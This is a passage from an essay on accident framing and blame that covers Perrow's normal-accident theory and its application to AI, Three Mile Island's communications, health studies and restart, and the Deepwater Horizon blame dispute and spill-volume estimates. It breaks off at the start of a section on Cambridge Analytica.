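In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that most of those involved were following their organisation's rules, and that the popular story of managers who knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives was wrong. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the shuttle's rubber rings on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, found that there was still a margin of safety, and accepted it. Because each shuttle came back, they came to treat damage that the original design did not allow for as normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". The operators at the ammonia warehouse who silenced a false alarm forty times in a month had come to treat it as normal in a similar way.

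Turner and Vaughan give critics a way to blame an organisation without identifying a wrongdoer. Their accounts also allow that a disaster could have been prevented, because an outsider with authority to stop the work might have noticed what insiders no longer saw. The drawback is that courts and newspapers look for somebody who made a bad decision, and in Vaughan's account each decision looked reasonable to the people making it.

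### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers gave a more hopeful answer to Perrow. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as American air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff worry constantly about small failures, distrust simple explanations, and let the people who know most make decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank. If organisations can work this way in the top right-hand cell of Perrow's chart, accidents there are not inevitable.

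Leveson and colleagues, who are mostly engineers, think that both camps have misclassified systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Its safety record is therefore weak evidence about tightly coupled systems. Perrow agrees that the separation rules loosened the coupling.

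Leveson and colleagues are just as hard on Perrow. By his chart, nuclear weapons and airliners should have bad safety records, but no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident when they wrote, and airliners crash very rarely. They also object that he placed manufacturing among the safest systems although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. That example is unfair, because his chart lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Their objection to his definitions is stronger, because Perrow gives examples of complexity and coupling instead of a way to measure them. He also concedes that he may have partly inferred how complex a system was from how often it failed. If so, no accident record could disprove the claim that complex systems fail more often.

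Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring complexity before they count accidents. Perrow cites a study of petroleum plants by Wolf and Berniker that measured both complexity and coupling and, he says, supported the theory. That is encouraging, but the study covers one industry, and Perrow is not a neutral judge of it. Leveson and colleagues recommend judging particular designs instead of whole industries, because engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a plant will be. Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly safer than American ones but less efficient. This concession helps critics, who can ask why a company chose a less forgiving design without having to prove that all reactors are bound to fail.

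The safety record of airliners also helps the industry less than it seems to. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that engineers know how safe airliners are from their record in flight rather than from calculations. Critical parts are commonly required to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and a single part would have to run for over 114,000 years to demonstrate that. The flight record carries over to new aircraft because manufacturers change designs slowly. Reactors are too few and too varied to build up such a record.

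### Applying the theory to AI

Several researchers have applied Perrow's theory to AI. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, argues that AI systems are prone to normal accidents and that their regulators should plan for them. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, argue that AI systems are already highly complex and will become tightly coupled as more of them interact directly, so a normal accident is only a matter of time. Dietterich (2019), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, draws instead on the rival theory of high-reliability organisations and recommends that people and AI systems in high-risk work should together function as such an organisation.

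These papers argue by analogy, and none measures complexity or coupling in a way that would predict which AI systems fail most. "Complex" may also mean something different for AI. Perrow described operators who were confused by interactions between parts that engineers had designed and understood separately. Nobody designed the inner parts of a large language model one by one, and the model can give a harmful answer without any part failing.

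Coupling depends mostly on how a company uses the model. It is loose when a person reads a letter the model drafted before sending it, because the person can stop and think, and much tighter when the same model can run code or move money without asking. A company chooses which of these to sell, so it can't easily treat the tight coupling as unavoidable. Perrow also gives a reason to be cautious about predicting a chain of failures. Before 2000, many people feared that a date fault in old software would bring down connected systems around the world. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

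It is unclear whether AI companies can learn as aircraft makers did. Millions of people may use copies of one model, which gives its maker far more experience than any reactor operator has. But companies replace their models every few months, and a good record for one version may be little evidence of how the next will perform.

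## How much harm Three Mile Island did

The two sides agree on most of what happened inside the reactor at Three Mile Island, but not on whether the accident was serious. Defenders of nuclear power point out that no one died. On the fortieth anniversary, Tubb (2019), who worked for the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, wrote in *Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident Wasn’t All It’s Cracked Up to Be* that if this was America's worst nuclear accident, the date should be "a day of celebration". Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, says in its *Legal History of Three Mile Island* that the plant came within 30 minutes of a full meltdown and that large amounts of radiation escaped unmonitored into the community.

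### What the company said

The utility, Metropolitan Edison, reassured the public from the first morning, and *Three Mile Island and lessons in crisis communication* (Pell, 2020) traces how quickly that approach failed. A local radio station broke the news at 8:25 a.m., after a company spokesman had told it that a pump had failed and the public was in no danger. At 10:55 the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relying on the company's account, announced that everything was under control. He learned that afternoon that the plant had been releasing radioactive gas. Jack Herbein, the vice president managing the accident, hadn't mentioned it to reporters because "it didn't come up". By 4:30, less than six hours after Scranton's announcement, the company had lost the state government's confidence, and Scranton told the press that it had given him and them conflicting information.

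The company did no better with reporters. During the crisis it put out a release claiming that the plant was "cooling according to design". Its head of public relations later defended the phrase by arguing that engineers design plants to survive accidents, so a plant surviving one is working as designed. Herbein told a press conference that he saw no need to report "each and every thing that we do". By Saturday the White House had instructed the company to refer all questions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and reporters didn't object. On Monday the company announced that a hydrogen bubble, which officials had feared might explode, was essentially gone. That was close to the truth, but the *Harrisburg Evening News* printed "MET ED SAYS" in huge type above the story.

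This wasn't necessarily dishonesty. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found no systematic attempt at a cover-up, but it concluded that officials and the press had served the public's right to information badly. The company often didn't know what was happening in the reactor, and its president said some weeks later that it should have been more pessimistic.

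Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant who covered the accident, thinks the utility's decisive mistake was to start with the most hopeful account the known facts allowed. In Power Magazine's *The Communications Failures Lessons of Three Mile Island*, he argues that a company that does this has to keep announcing that things are worse than it thought, until nobody believes it even when it is right. On the Friday after the accident, the head of Pennsylvania's emergency agency saw a radiation measurement that a helicopter had taken inside the plume of gas and thought it came from a populated area. The utility could have corrected him, but according to Sandman, Governor Dick Thornburgh no longer trusted the utility enough to ask. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The company's lost credibility doesn't fully explain this, since NRC officials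 also recommended evacuation that day after misinterpreting a burst of radiation.

The state health department warned that radioactive iodine would probably turn up in milk, kept testing, found none, and softened its warnings over two weeks. When it declared the milk safe, nearly everyone believed it, and the dairies recovered quickly.

Tubb blames "media drama" for the fear. The commission's task force on public information expected to find sensational reporting when it analysed the first week's coverage by the networks, wire services and major newspapers. Of the passages that were clearly alarming or reassuring, 60% were reassuring, and on technical matters 73% were. But as Sandman points out, the quantity of coverage may have frightened people whatever it contained. Local people could also see that the officials reassuring them were worried and confused.

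### The industry's campaign

Other companies and trade bodies then joined the argument. *Nuclear snow job*, Feeney's article in the magazine *Power Line*, criticised them for budgeting money to play down the accident and counter anti-nuclear arguments. The article's list includes Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, the engineering firm Bechtel, the Atomic Industrial Forum (the industry's trade association), the utilities' research institute and a group called Nuclear Energy Women. Utilities passed the cost on to their customers, so people who had fled the accident could be paying, through their electricity bills, for publicity that described it as minor.

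The best-documented piece of this messaging came seven years later, after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Ann Bisconti was then doing research for the U.S. Council for Energy Awareness, a forerunner of the Nuclear Energy Institute. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Bisconti 2021) describes how the council, which was already preparing safety messages when the news arrived, revised them and tested them overnight in 50 interviews. Interviewers showed people nine cards, each with one theme and its supporting points.

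Two themes did best. One was that the industry had used Three Mile Island to become safer, in particular by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to enforce high standards. The other was that American reactors have containment, a thick shell of steel and reinforced concrete, which Chernobyl lacked. People weren't impressed by the praise for the industry in President Reagan's energy plan because they saw it as politics. Reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, but most people did not believe this.

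Within a week of the Chernobyl accident, the *Washington Post* and other papers carried an advertisement with a diagram of a containment building and the headline "Why what happened at Chernobyl didn't happen at Three Mile Island". Three Mile Island had been the industry's worst embarrassment for seven years, but the advertisement presented it as an example of an accident that went right. News anchors and even some sceptics repeated the comparison. In a poll that May, 66% of Americans recalled hearing or reading about differences between Soviet and American plants, and 43% did five years later. These figures measure whether people had come across the argument, not whether they accepted it. Bisconti gives her colleagues some of the credit but thinks Americans were also eager to hear about inferior Soviet technology three months after the loss of Challenger.

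The advertisement's main point was sound. Chernobyl had no containment of the American kind, and a huge amount of radioactive material escaped, whereas the containment at Three Mile Island kept most of it in. But the claim that all American nuclear plants had containment was overstated. The government's N Reactor at Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium and supplied steam for electricity, had none. It was shut for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted. Some containments were also weaker than others. In June 1986 Harold Denton, the NRC official who had calmed reporters at Three Mile Island, told an industry meeting that the containment on Mark 1 reactors, the type used at Fukushima, had about a 90% chance of failing in a severe accident.

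### What the health studies found

Nobody measured the radiation that individual residents received, so the official figures come from instruments around the plant and from models. Federal agencies estimated that the two million people living nearest received an average of about one millirem above normal, and that the most exposed person off the site received less than 100 millirem. People in the area get 100 to 125 millirem every year from natural sources.

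A rule of thumb in radiation protection puts the chance of a fatal cancer at about 1 in 2,000 for each rem (1,000 millirem). Two million people exposed to one millirem each receive 2,000 rem in total, which implies about one death. Experts disagree about whether the rule holds at doses this low, so the true number may be zero. The claim that "no one died" could therefore be wrong by one person, but that death would be undetectable among the roughly 400,000 of those people who would die of cancer anyway.

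This limits what any study of the neighbours can show. A good study should detect no harm if the official doses are right, or even if the true doses were five times higher, because five extra deaths would be too few to detect among the rest. A study could only detect a release many times larger than the official one.

*Cancer near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant* (Hatch, Beyea and colleagues, 1990), a Columbia University study, used hospital records of 5,493 cancers diagnosed between 1975 and 1985 among the roughly 160,000 people living within ten miles of the plant. The researchers divided the area into 69 tracts, used wind and terrain to estimate how much of the release had reached each one, and tested whether cancer had become more common where more of it went. Adult leukaemia and childhood cancers as a group, which they considered most likely to respond to radiation, showed no such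 pattern. Childhood leukaemia did look higher in the more exposed tracts, but there were only four cases.

Lung cancer was also more common in the more exposed tracts. The Columbia team didn't think radiation was the reason, because lung cancer usually takes ten years or more to appear after exposure and the team could adjust for smoking only indirectly. In a second paper they reported that cancer rates close to the plant had risen in 1982 and 1983 and then fallen, without following the modelled path of the radiation. Worried residents may have gone to the doctor more often and had their cancers found sooner.

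Wing, Richardson and colleagues (1997), in *A Reevaluation of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Steve Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, was advising lawyers for residents who were suing over the accident. His team adjusted for differences between the tracts in income, education and earlier cancer rates, and found that lung cancer, leukaemia and cancer overall rose with estimated dose. The result for lung cancer was about three times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

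Wing's team mainly objected that the Columbia team had assumed the doses were too small to cause cancer, and so was bound to explain away any link it found. Wing's team thought the official doses might be wrong. The monitor on the plant's vent stack had gone off its scale, the utility had dosimeters at only about 20 places around the plant in the first days, and a narrow plume could have passed between them. Some residents remembered a metallic taste, reddened skin, vomiting and hair loss, which are symptoms of very high doses.

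This is a fair objection to the argument from low doses, but there is evidence about the doses that doesn't depend on the utility's instruments. Government scientists examined camera film from shops near the plant, which radiation would have fogged, and found no fogging. The vomiting and hair loss would have required something like a thousand times the official maximum dose, and it is hard to see how a release on that scale could have missed every dosimeter and every roll of film.

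A University of Pittsburgh study had data on individual people, which both earlier teams had lacked. The state health department had registered people living within five miles soon after the accident and asked them about smoking. Talbott, Youk and colleagues (2003), in *Long-Term Follow-Up of the Residents of the Three Mile Island Accident Area*, followed 32,135 of them until 1998. The men died of cancer at 103.7 percent of the local rate and the women at 99.8 percent. After accounting for smoking, the team found no significant link between estimated dose and lung cancer deaths, which counts against Wing's strongest result.

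The study's one awkward finding was that men with estimated doses of 20 millirem or more died of cancers of the blood and lymph system about two and a half times as often as men with the lowest doses. Based on data from atomic bomb survivors, doses that small should raise the rate by well under 1%. So either the dose estimates were too low by a factor of hundreds or something else was responsible. Chance is a serious possibility, because the team compared many causes of death and the trend across dose groups was not statistically significant. The team said it could not definitively exclude a link.

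All three studies depend on modelled doses, and the Pittsburgh study counted only deaths. Together they make a large toll very unlikely, since a doubling of cancer deaths near the plant would have shown up, but they can't rule out a handful of extra deaths.

The harm that researchers agree on is psychological. The Kemeny Commission named severe mental stress as the most serious health effect and thought it short-lived, but later studies found that it lasted for some people. More than a year after the accident, Baum, Gatchel and Schaeffer (1983) compared a few dozen people living near the plant with people living near an undamaged nuclear plant, near a coal plant and near no power plant. The Three Mile Island group reported more symptoms, did worse on tasks requiring concentration and had more stress hormones in their urine. Evelyn Bromet and her colleagues found more anxiety and depression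 in the year after the accident among mothers of young children living near Three Mile Island than among similar mothers near another Pennsylvania reactor. The samples were small, and the studies can't separate the effects of the accident from those of the year of clean-up and public argument that followed.

### What the death toll leaves out

The evidence on deaths therefore favors the defenders. Sandman even reports expert calculations that the ordinary air pollution around the plant was deadlier than the radiation that escaped, so the accident may have improved local health by closing factories for a few days. He agrees that not much happened in terms of health, "but awful things almost happened", and compares the plant to a drunk who crosses a highway blindfolded and reaches the other side.

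Risk depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 accidents of this kind kills 1,000 people and the rest kill no one. After 49 of the 50, the company can truthfully say that no one died, yet the accidents average 20 deaths each. To show that Three Mile Island was minor, the industry's defenders also have to show that it was unlikely to get much worse.

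The industry has a better case than campaigners usually allow on how close the accident came to a worse disaster. An inquiry for the NRC by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin (1980) concluded that much of the fuel would have begun to melt if the leaking valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes. Campaigners make a similar claim when they say the plant was 30 minutes from disaster. But when workers got cameras into the reactor in the 1980s, they found that about half the core had melted in the accident. Some 20 tonnes of it had run down to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, and the vessel held. Three Mile Island Alert is therefore wrong to say that the vessel "was destroyed", if that means it gave way. The Kemeny Commission had also calculated that the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held back most of the radioactivity even after a complete meltdown,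 though it said it couldn't be certain.

The same discovery shows how little anyone understood at the time. For years after the accident, experts underestimated how much of the core had melted. During the crisis itself, NRC officials feared that the hydrogen bubble would explode, and their own staff did not report until 1 May that it never could have. Whatever its death toll, the accident was also some evidence, like the later meltdowns, that reactors fail more often than the official calculations implied. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but American power reactors had run for only about 500 by 1979.

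This helps to explain why *Three Mile Island*, a history by the NRC's historian J. Samuel Walker, ranks an accident with few or no deaths as the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. It also bears on the evacuation. An NRC survey estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles left their homes, though the governor's advice applied to only a few thousand of them. Pell, whose mother and grandparents were among those who left, gives 76,000 for the area within ten miles. Tubb calls the evacuation "entirely unnecessary", and judging by the doses scientists later calculated, it was. But nobody had those doses on the Friday, and the residents who fled were about as frightened as the regulators were in private. If the company had been more candid, fewer of them might have gone. The evacuees' lost wages and fear are part of the harm, and critics can blame the company for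 them while defenders blame the officials who raised a false alarm.

### The argument over the restart

The accident did not damage Three Mile Island's other reactor, Unit 1, which went back into service in 1985 and ran until September 2019, when it closed because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, now plans to restart it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*, Microsoft has agreed to be the main customer for 20 years and the Department of Energy has lent $1 billion. In May 2025 the NRC let Constellation rename the reactor the Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center.

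World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported on 28 September that regulators and the Department of Energy had found the restart would have no significant environmental impact. According to Hall's *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026), the NRC still has to approve the restart before Constellation can load fuel, and federal officials expected the plant to produce power by the middle of 2027. Hall was reporting on the NRC's July public meeting about emergency plans and the environmental review.

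Coverage of the restart tends to treat the 1979 accident as a closed matter. Tom's Hardware, for example, says the partial meltdown had "relatively tame environmental consequences". That is fair, and Unit 1 did run for 34 years after it returned to service. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects on other grounds in Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand*. He says most American plants date from between 1970 and 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, while climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. He thinks the owners of the three closed plants now due to restart could make them safe enough if they spent the money, but that they aren't doing so. Engineers could test that claim by checking what floods and storms Unit 1 can withstand, and the 1979 death toll has no bearing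 on it.

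## Whose accident the Deepwater Horizon was

Metropolitan Edison had few outsiders to blame because it ran Three Mile Island with its own staff, but BP had several. On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of Macondo, a well about fifty miles off the Louisiana coast, and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven men died, the rig sank two days later, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had leased the site and planned the well, but only seven of the 126 people on board worked for it. Transocean, a Swiss-based drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed its crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement that should have sealed the well.

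### "Not our accident"

In the first nine days of the disaster, Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, told CNN that safety on the rig was Transocean's responsibility. Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), a blog about the industry, put the remark down to stress and lack of sleep. But Hayward went further on 3 May, when he told the BBC, "This was not our accident." Rowell (2010), in *BP*, a post for the campaign group Oil Change International, also quotes him as saying that the rig, equipment, people and systems were all Transocean's. In the same interview he accepted that BP had to stop the leak and clean up the oil. He also promised American audiences that BP would pay legitimate claims for damage, injury and lost business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010).

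Hayward was separating the cause from the remedy. A company can look decent by offering to pay, without admitting that it could have prevented the accident. Part of the offer added nothing to BP's obligations, since the law already made it pay for the clean-up whoever was at fault, but the offer also went beyond the $75 million to which the law then limited damages. In *Strategic framing in the BP crisis* (2012), a research team led by Friederike Schultz found the same separation in BP's press releases, which presented the company as solving the crisis and distanced it from the cause.

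Some observers thought at the time that this was working. In *So far BP has said the right words*, a comment piece in the *Independent*, McCarthy judged that BP might be getting its public relations right because it wasn't quibbling about the clean-up. Rowell's counterframe went back to the year before the accident, when BP wrote to the Department of the Interior to oppose "extensive, prescriptive regulations" on offshore safety, arguing that voluntary programmes were working. If weak safeguards were part of the cause, BP had helped to keep them weak, whoever owned the rig.

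MPR News' *Blame game begins in wake of Gulf oil spill* reports the testimony that executives of all three companies gave to a Senate committee on 11 May. Lamar McKay, chairman of BP America, blamed Transocean's blowout preventer, a 450-ton set of valves on the seabed that should have shut the well in an emergency. Steven Newman of Transocean replied that offshore projects "begin and end with the operator", which was BP, and raised doubts about Halliburton's cement. Tim Probert of Halliburton said his company had followed BP's plan.

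Most of this was true. Each company had done part of the work under contract, and each placed the cause just outside its own part. Senator Robert Menendez called this a "liability chase" (Rowell, 2010, *Message from a Blow-out*). McKay would call BP "a responsible party", a term with a legal meaning, but not "the" responsible party. Lisa Murkowski, the committee's senior Republican and a supporter of drilling, warned the executives that if the spill ended offshore drilling, none of them would have any work there. The companies shared an interest in a narrow explanation, but each also needed the fault to lie with one of the others.

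### Eight findings and no single cause

BP published its own investigation on 8 September 2010. Mark Bly, BP's head of safety, had led a team of about 50, mostly engineers, and their 193-page report set out eight findings. The cement around the bottom of the well had failed to keep out oil and gas, and so had the barriers inside the casing, the steel pipe that lines the well. BP and Transocean staff had misread a pressure test. For 40 minutes the rig crew had missed signs that oil and gas were entering the well. They had responded wrongly when they noticed, and had sent the gas into equipment that vented it onto the rig. The rig's fire and gas system had not prevented the explosion, and the blowout preventer had not sealed the well.

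Bly's team attributed the disaster to a "complex and interlinked series" of mechanical failures, human judgments and other factors involving several companies, rather than to any single action. Bob Dudley, who was about to replace Hayward, said the findings made it even clearer that the explosion was "a shared responsibility among many entities".

This account helped BP because a company that makes one reckless decision may be grossly negligent, but one that contributed a few of many small errors probably isn't. Gross negligence is a much more serious finding than ordinary carelessness and would multiply the fines. The Independent's *Backlash begins as BP attempts to spread blame for rig explosion* explained that it would also leave BP to bear the costs alone, whereas shared fault might let it recover some of them from its contractors. The Reuters report in Insurance Journal quotes Citigroup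 analysts who thought the findings appeared "to support the case for no negligence", though they doubted that anyone would accept them as objective. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) states on its opening page that the investigators had not weighed the evidence against legal standards.

The wording resembles Perrow's description of a normal accident, in which small failures combine. But Perrow asked why the system was complex and who chose to run it that way, while BP's team mostly limited its investigation to the rig. Bly said that using six centralisers, which keep the casing in the middle of the hole, was an "incorrect decision" when Halliburton had recommended 21, but that it hadn't contributed to the accident. The *Independent* noted that the team also ruled out the type of casing as a cause, though internal documents suggested BP had chosen it because it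 was cheaper.

Transocean called BP's investigation "self-serving" and said it concealed the critical factor, BP's "fatally flawed well design", along with a series of decisions that saved money and increased risk. Halliburton complained of "substantial omissions and inaccuracies" and repeated that it had worked to BP's specifications. Both said their contracts obliged BP to cover their liabilities. Representative Edward Markey said BP had explicitly accepted responsibility for "half of one" of the eight findings.

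### Three official answers

The national commission that President Obama appointed in May 2010 published its chapter on the causes in January 2011. McCoy (2011), in *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*, quotes its main conclusion, "a single overarching failure – a failure of management" at BP, Transocean and Halliburton. This contradicted BP's account, because the commission attributed the many errors on the rig to one underlying cause.

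The commission also rejected the explanation given by BP's competitors, who had said that BP took risks they would not have taken (Mother Jones, 2011). At a hearing in June 2010, Markey had already pointed out that several of these companies' plans for a Gulf spill were nearly identical to BP's and that some included measures to protect walruses, which don't live there. The commissioners attributed the blowout to "systemic" root causes rather than to "rogue industry or government officials", and they expected another one without significant reform of both industry and government.

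The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, summarised the commission's finding for its readers in *Commission Identifies Deepwater Horizon Missteps* (Van Ryan, 2011). Van Ryan kept the word "systemic" but shortened the quotation, so that the commission seemed to deny that the accident came from "a rogue industry". The commission had denied that a few bad individuals were to blame, which is closer to criticism of the industry than to praise. The misleading cut may have been careless editing.

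The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator ran a separate joint investigation. In April 2011 the Coast Guard criticised Transocean's safety culture. The regulator's panel reported in September 2011. It held BP ultimately responsible as operator and found that all three companies had broken federal rules. It found no evidence that the rules themselves had caused the blowout, but thought stronger rules might have made the blowout less likely. The panel belonged to the agency that had written the rules and, when it was called the Minerals Management Service, had approved BP's plans for the well.

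In September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier, who heard the main civil case in New Orleans, assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial*).

His finding against BP rests mainly on the pressure test. Before leaving the well, the crew was going to replace the heavy drilling mud, which held down the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. To check the seal first, they lowered the pressure in the well and watched for pressure from below. One gauge showed pressure and another didn't. Don Vidrine, BP's senior man on duty, accepted the test anyway, and all the experts at the trial, including BP's, agreed that he was wrong. At about nine that evening Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, told Vidrine in effect that he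 couldn't call the test a success with those readings. Either man could have stopped the work and repeated the test in the roughly 36 minutes that remained, but neither did.

Barbier's second ground was a series of eight negligent acts by BP. He thought profit drove three of them. One was skipping a test of the cement, and another was pumping leftover material into the well, which blocked a line and produced the misleading reading. In BP's favour, he didn't count the six centralisers as a cause, nor the type of casing, which was part of the design that Transocean called fatally flawed.

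Transocean's crew had misread the same test, reacted too late and failed to maintain the blowout preventer properly. Barbier gave the company less than half of BP's share because BP had contributed to most of these failures and its actions leading to the disaster had spanned a longer period, while the crew had only minutes to respond. Halliburton's cement was unstable, and Barbier called the company's conduct over it egregious, including its later destruction of computer simulations. But he concluded that the cement had gone to the wrong place through a break in the casing, so its quality made no difference. He gave Halliburton its 3% for failing to monitor the well.

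These percentages can't settle the commission's question, because Barbier had to divide the fault among the companies on trial, and the regulator wasn't one of them. Another part of the case shows that the two verdicts are compatible. BP had no device ready for capping a deepwater well, and building or planning one beforehand would have saved time. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015), Barbier held that this wasn't gross negligence, largely because no regulation required such a device and no other company kept one. The industry-wide lack of preparation that the commission criticized therefore helped BP in court.

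### How much oil

BP couldn't present the spill as minor for long, but for a month the official figure was about a tenth of the true one.

| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | BP and the Coast Guard | Up to 1,000 |
| 28 April | Coast Guard, citing government scientists | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, oceanographer | 26,500 |
| 19 May | Steven Wereley, mechanical engineer | About 50,000 |
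| 27 May | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000 to 25,000 |
| 15 June | Same group with two cabinet secretaries | 35,000 to 60,000 |

*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft working paper by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces the history of these numbers. The figure of 1,000 barrels a day seems to have come from BP without any supporting documents. The 5,000 figure came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who e-mailed an unsolicited page because he thought 1,000 was far too low. He assumed a hole 40 centimetres wide, with fluid leaving at 15 centimetres a second and half of it oil, which gave about 5,100 barrels a day. But he thought the speed might be as high as 30 centimetres a second, which would double the result, and he left out a second leak. He called it a very rough estimate. The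 government kept the 5,000 figure until 27 May.

Better estimates became possible when BP released thirty seconds of underwater video on 12 May. Wereley used software that tracks billows in the plume from frame to frame, and two other scientists used different methods. All three got results far above 5,000 barrels a day. BP replied that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately. On 24 May it wrote to a congressional committee that 5,000 was the "most scientifically informed judgment", although its own documents gave an expected range of 5,000 to 40,000. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress with that letter.

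The government wasn't candid either. Its responders were preparing for a much larger spill but never told the public how large. The staff heard that when NOAA asked to publish its worst-case models, the White House budget office refused.

The low figure made the spill look much less historic. At 5,000 barrels a day, the well would have taken over seven weeks to match the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska in 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, the well passed that total in four or five days. However, Barbier found no proof that BP's misstatements delayed the capping of the well, because the government's scientists had never trusted the number. The misstatements did harm public confidence, including confidence in the government.

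The size of the spill mattered in court because the fine under the Clean Water Act depends on the number of barrels spilled. The government argued that 5 million barrels had left the reservoir, close to its published estimate of 4.9 million, while BP put the figure at 3.26 million. BP argued that cement in the well, parts of the blowout preventer and a kink in the broken pipe above it restricted the flow at first, then wore away over weeks. The government argued that the flow was strongest at the start and fell as the reservoir emptied. The two sides also disagreed about how compressible the rock was, because more compressible rock squeezes out more oil as the pressure falls. BP relied on laboratory tests, but the government objected that only three samples had been tested and that nearly half of the 44 collected were too fragile to test.

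At trial, even BP estimated the mid-May flow at 24,900 barrels a day or more, about five times the figure it was giving Congress at the time. Judge Barbier set the total at 4 million barrels without explaining how he arrived at the number. Both sides agreed to subtract the 810,000 barrels that ships had collected, which left 3.19 million.

The maximum fine was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 for gross negligence, which gives these ceilings:

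| Whose volume | Barrels spilled | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's | 2.45 million | $2.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Barbier's | 3.19 million | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |
| The government's | 4.19 million | $4.6 billion | $18.0 billion |

The dispute about volume could change the maximum penalty by a factor of 1.7, and the dispute about gross negligence could change it by a factor of almost four. BP therefore stood to gain more from the argument for "shared responsibility" than from a lower estimate of the flow.

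### Who won

BP lost the argument about blame. In November 2010, after leaving the company, Hayward told the BBC that the US administration "had not created this mess. We had", as Oil Change International noted with satisfaction. Two years later BP pleaded guilty to the manslaughter of the eleven men. But the operator-error account still gave the company some protection. Barbier thought BP's employees had behaved badly enough to justify punitive damages, and he remarked that oil and gas under pressure don't react differently when an executive misreads the test. He couldn't award the damages, because the appeals court's precedent required recklessness by someone who made company policy, and Vidrine and Hafle did not make policy.

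BP meanwhile spent heavily on its image, and told Congress that its advertising from April to July 2010 had cost about $93 million. The ads competed with news coverage of the spill. The Pew Research Center's study *100 Days of Gushing Oil* (2010) found that the spill took up 22% of American news coverage over that period and that BP and Hayward came off worse than the Obama administration.

Advertising from before the accident may have helped BP more. The economists Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings studied the company's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign of 2000 to 2008, which presented it as environmentally minded. In the month after the spill, BP petrol stations sold about 4% less fuel and their margins fell by about 3 cents a gallon, but prices fell less where people had seen more of the campaign. This is evidence that a good reputation reduces a company's losses, but it doesn't show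 that customers accepted BP's explanation.

BP settled in 2015 for about $20.8 billion, including $5.5 billion in penalties under the Clean Water Act. Those penalties were 40% of the maximum, but $2 billion more than BP could have owed for ordinary negligence, given the spill volume Judge Barbier found. His finding of gross negligence therefore probably cost BP at least $2 billion. Its contractors paid far less. Halliburton, for example, had settled most of its private claims for $1.1 billion, Courthouse News Service reported.

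Critics of offshore drilling gained the least. The government stopped new deepwater drilling in May 2010 but lifted the ban that October. It broke up the Minerals Management Service to separate safety enforcement from lease sales, and it tightened the rules on wells. Oil companies built the capping equipment they had lacked. But Congress never passed the commission's main safety proposals, or Menendez's bill to raise the $75 million limit on damages to $10 billion. By 2019 the Gulf was producing about 1.9 million barrels a day, more than before the spill, and public support for drilling had long since recovered.

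The focus on BP may have helped the rest of the industry, since a country has less reason to change the rules once it has punished the culprit. There are other explanations, though. The Gulf states depended on drilling and fought the ban, and Republicans, who mostly supported drilling, won the House that November, two months before the commission reported.

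## Whether Cambridge Analytica abused Facebook or used it as designed

BP blamed its contractors, whereas in March 2018 Facebook blamed an outsider who had used its service. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected data about tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook and its critics agreed that he had broken the company's rules by passing the data on. But he had collected it through access that Facebook then offered to every developer, and critics considered that access the real scandal.

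### How one quiz reached tens of millions of people

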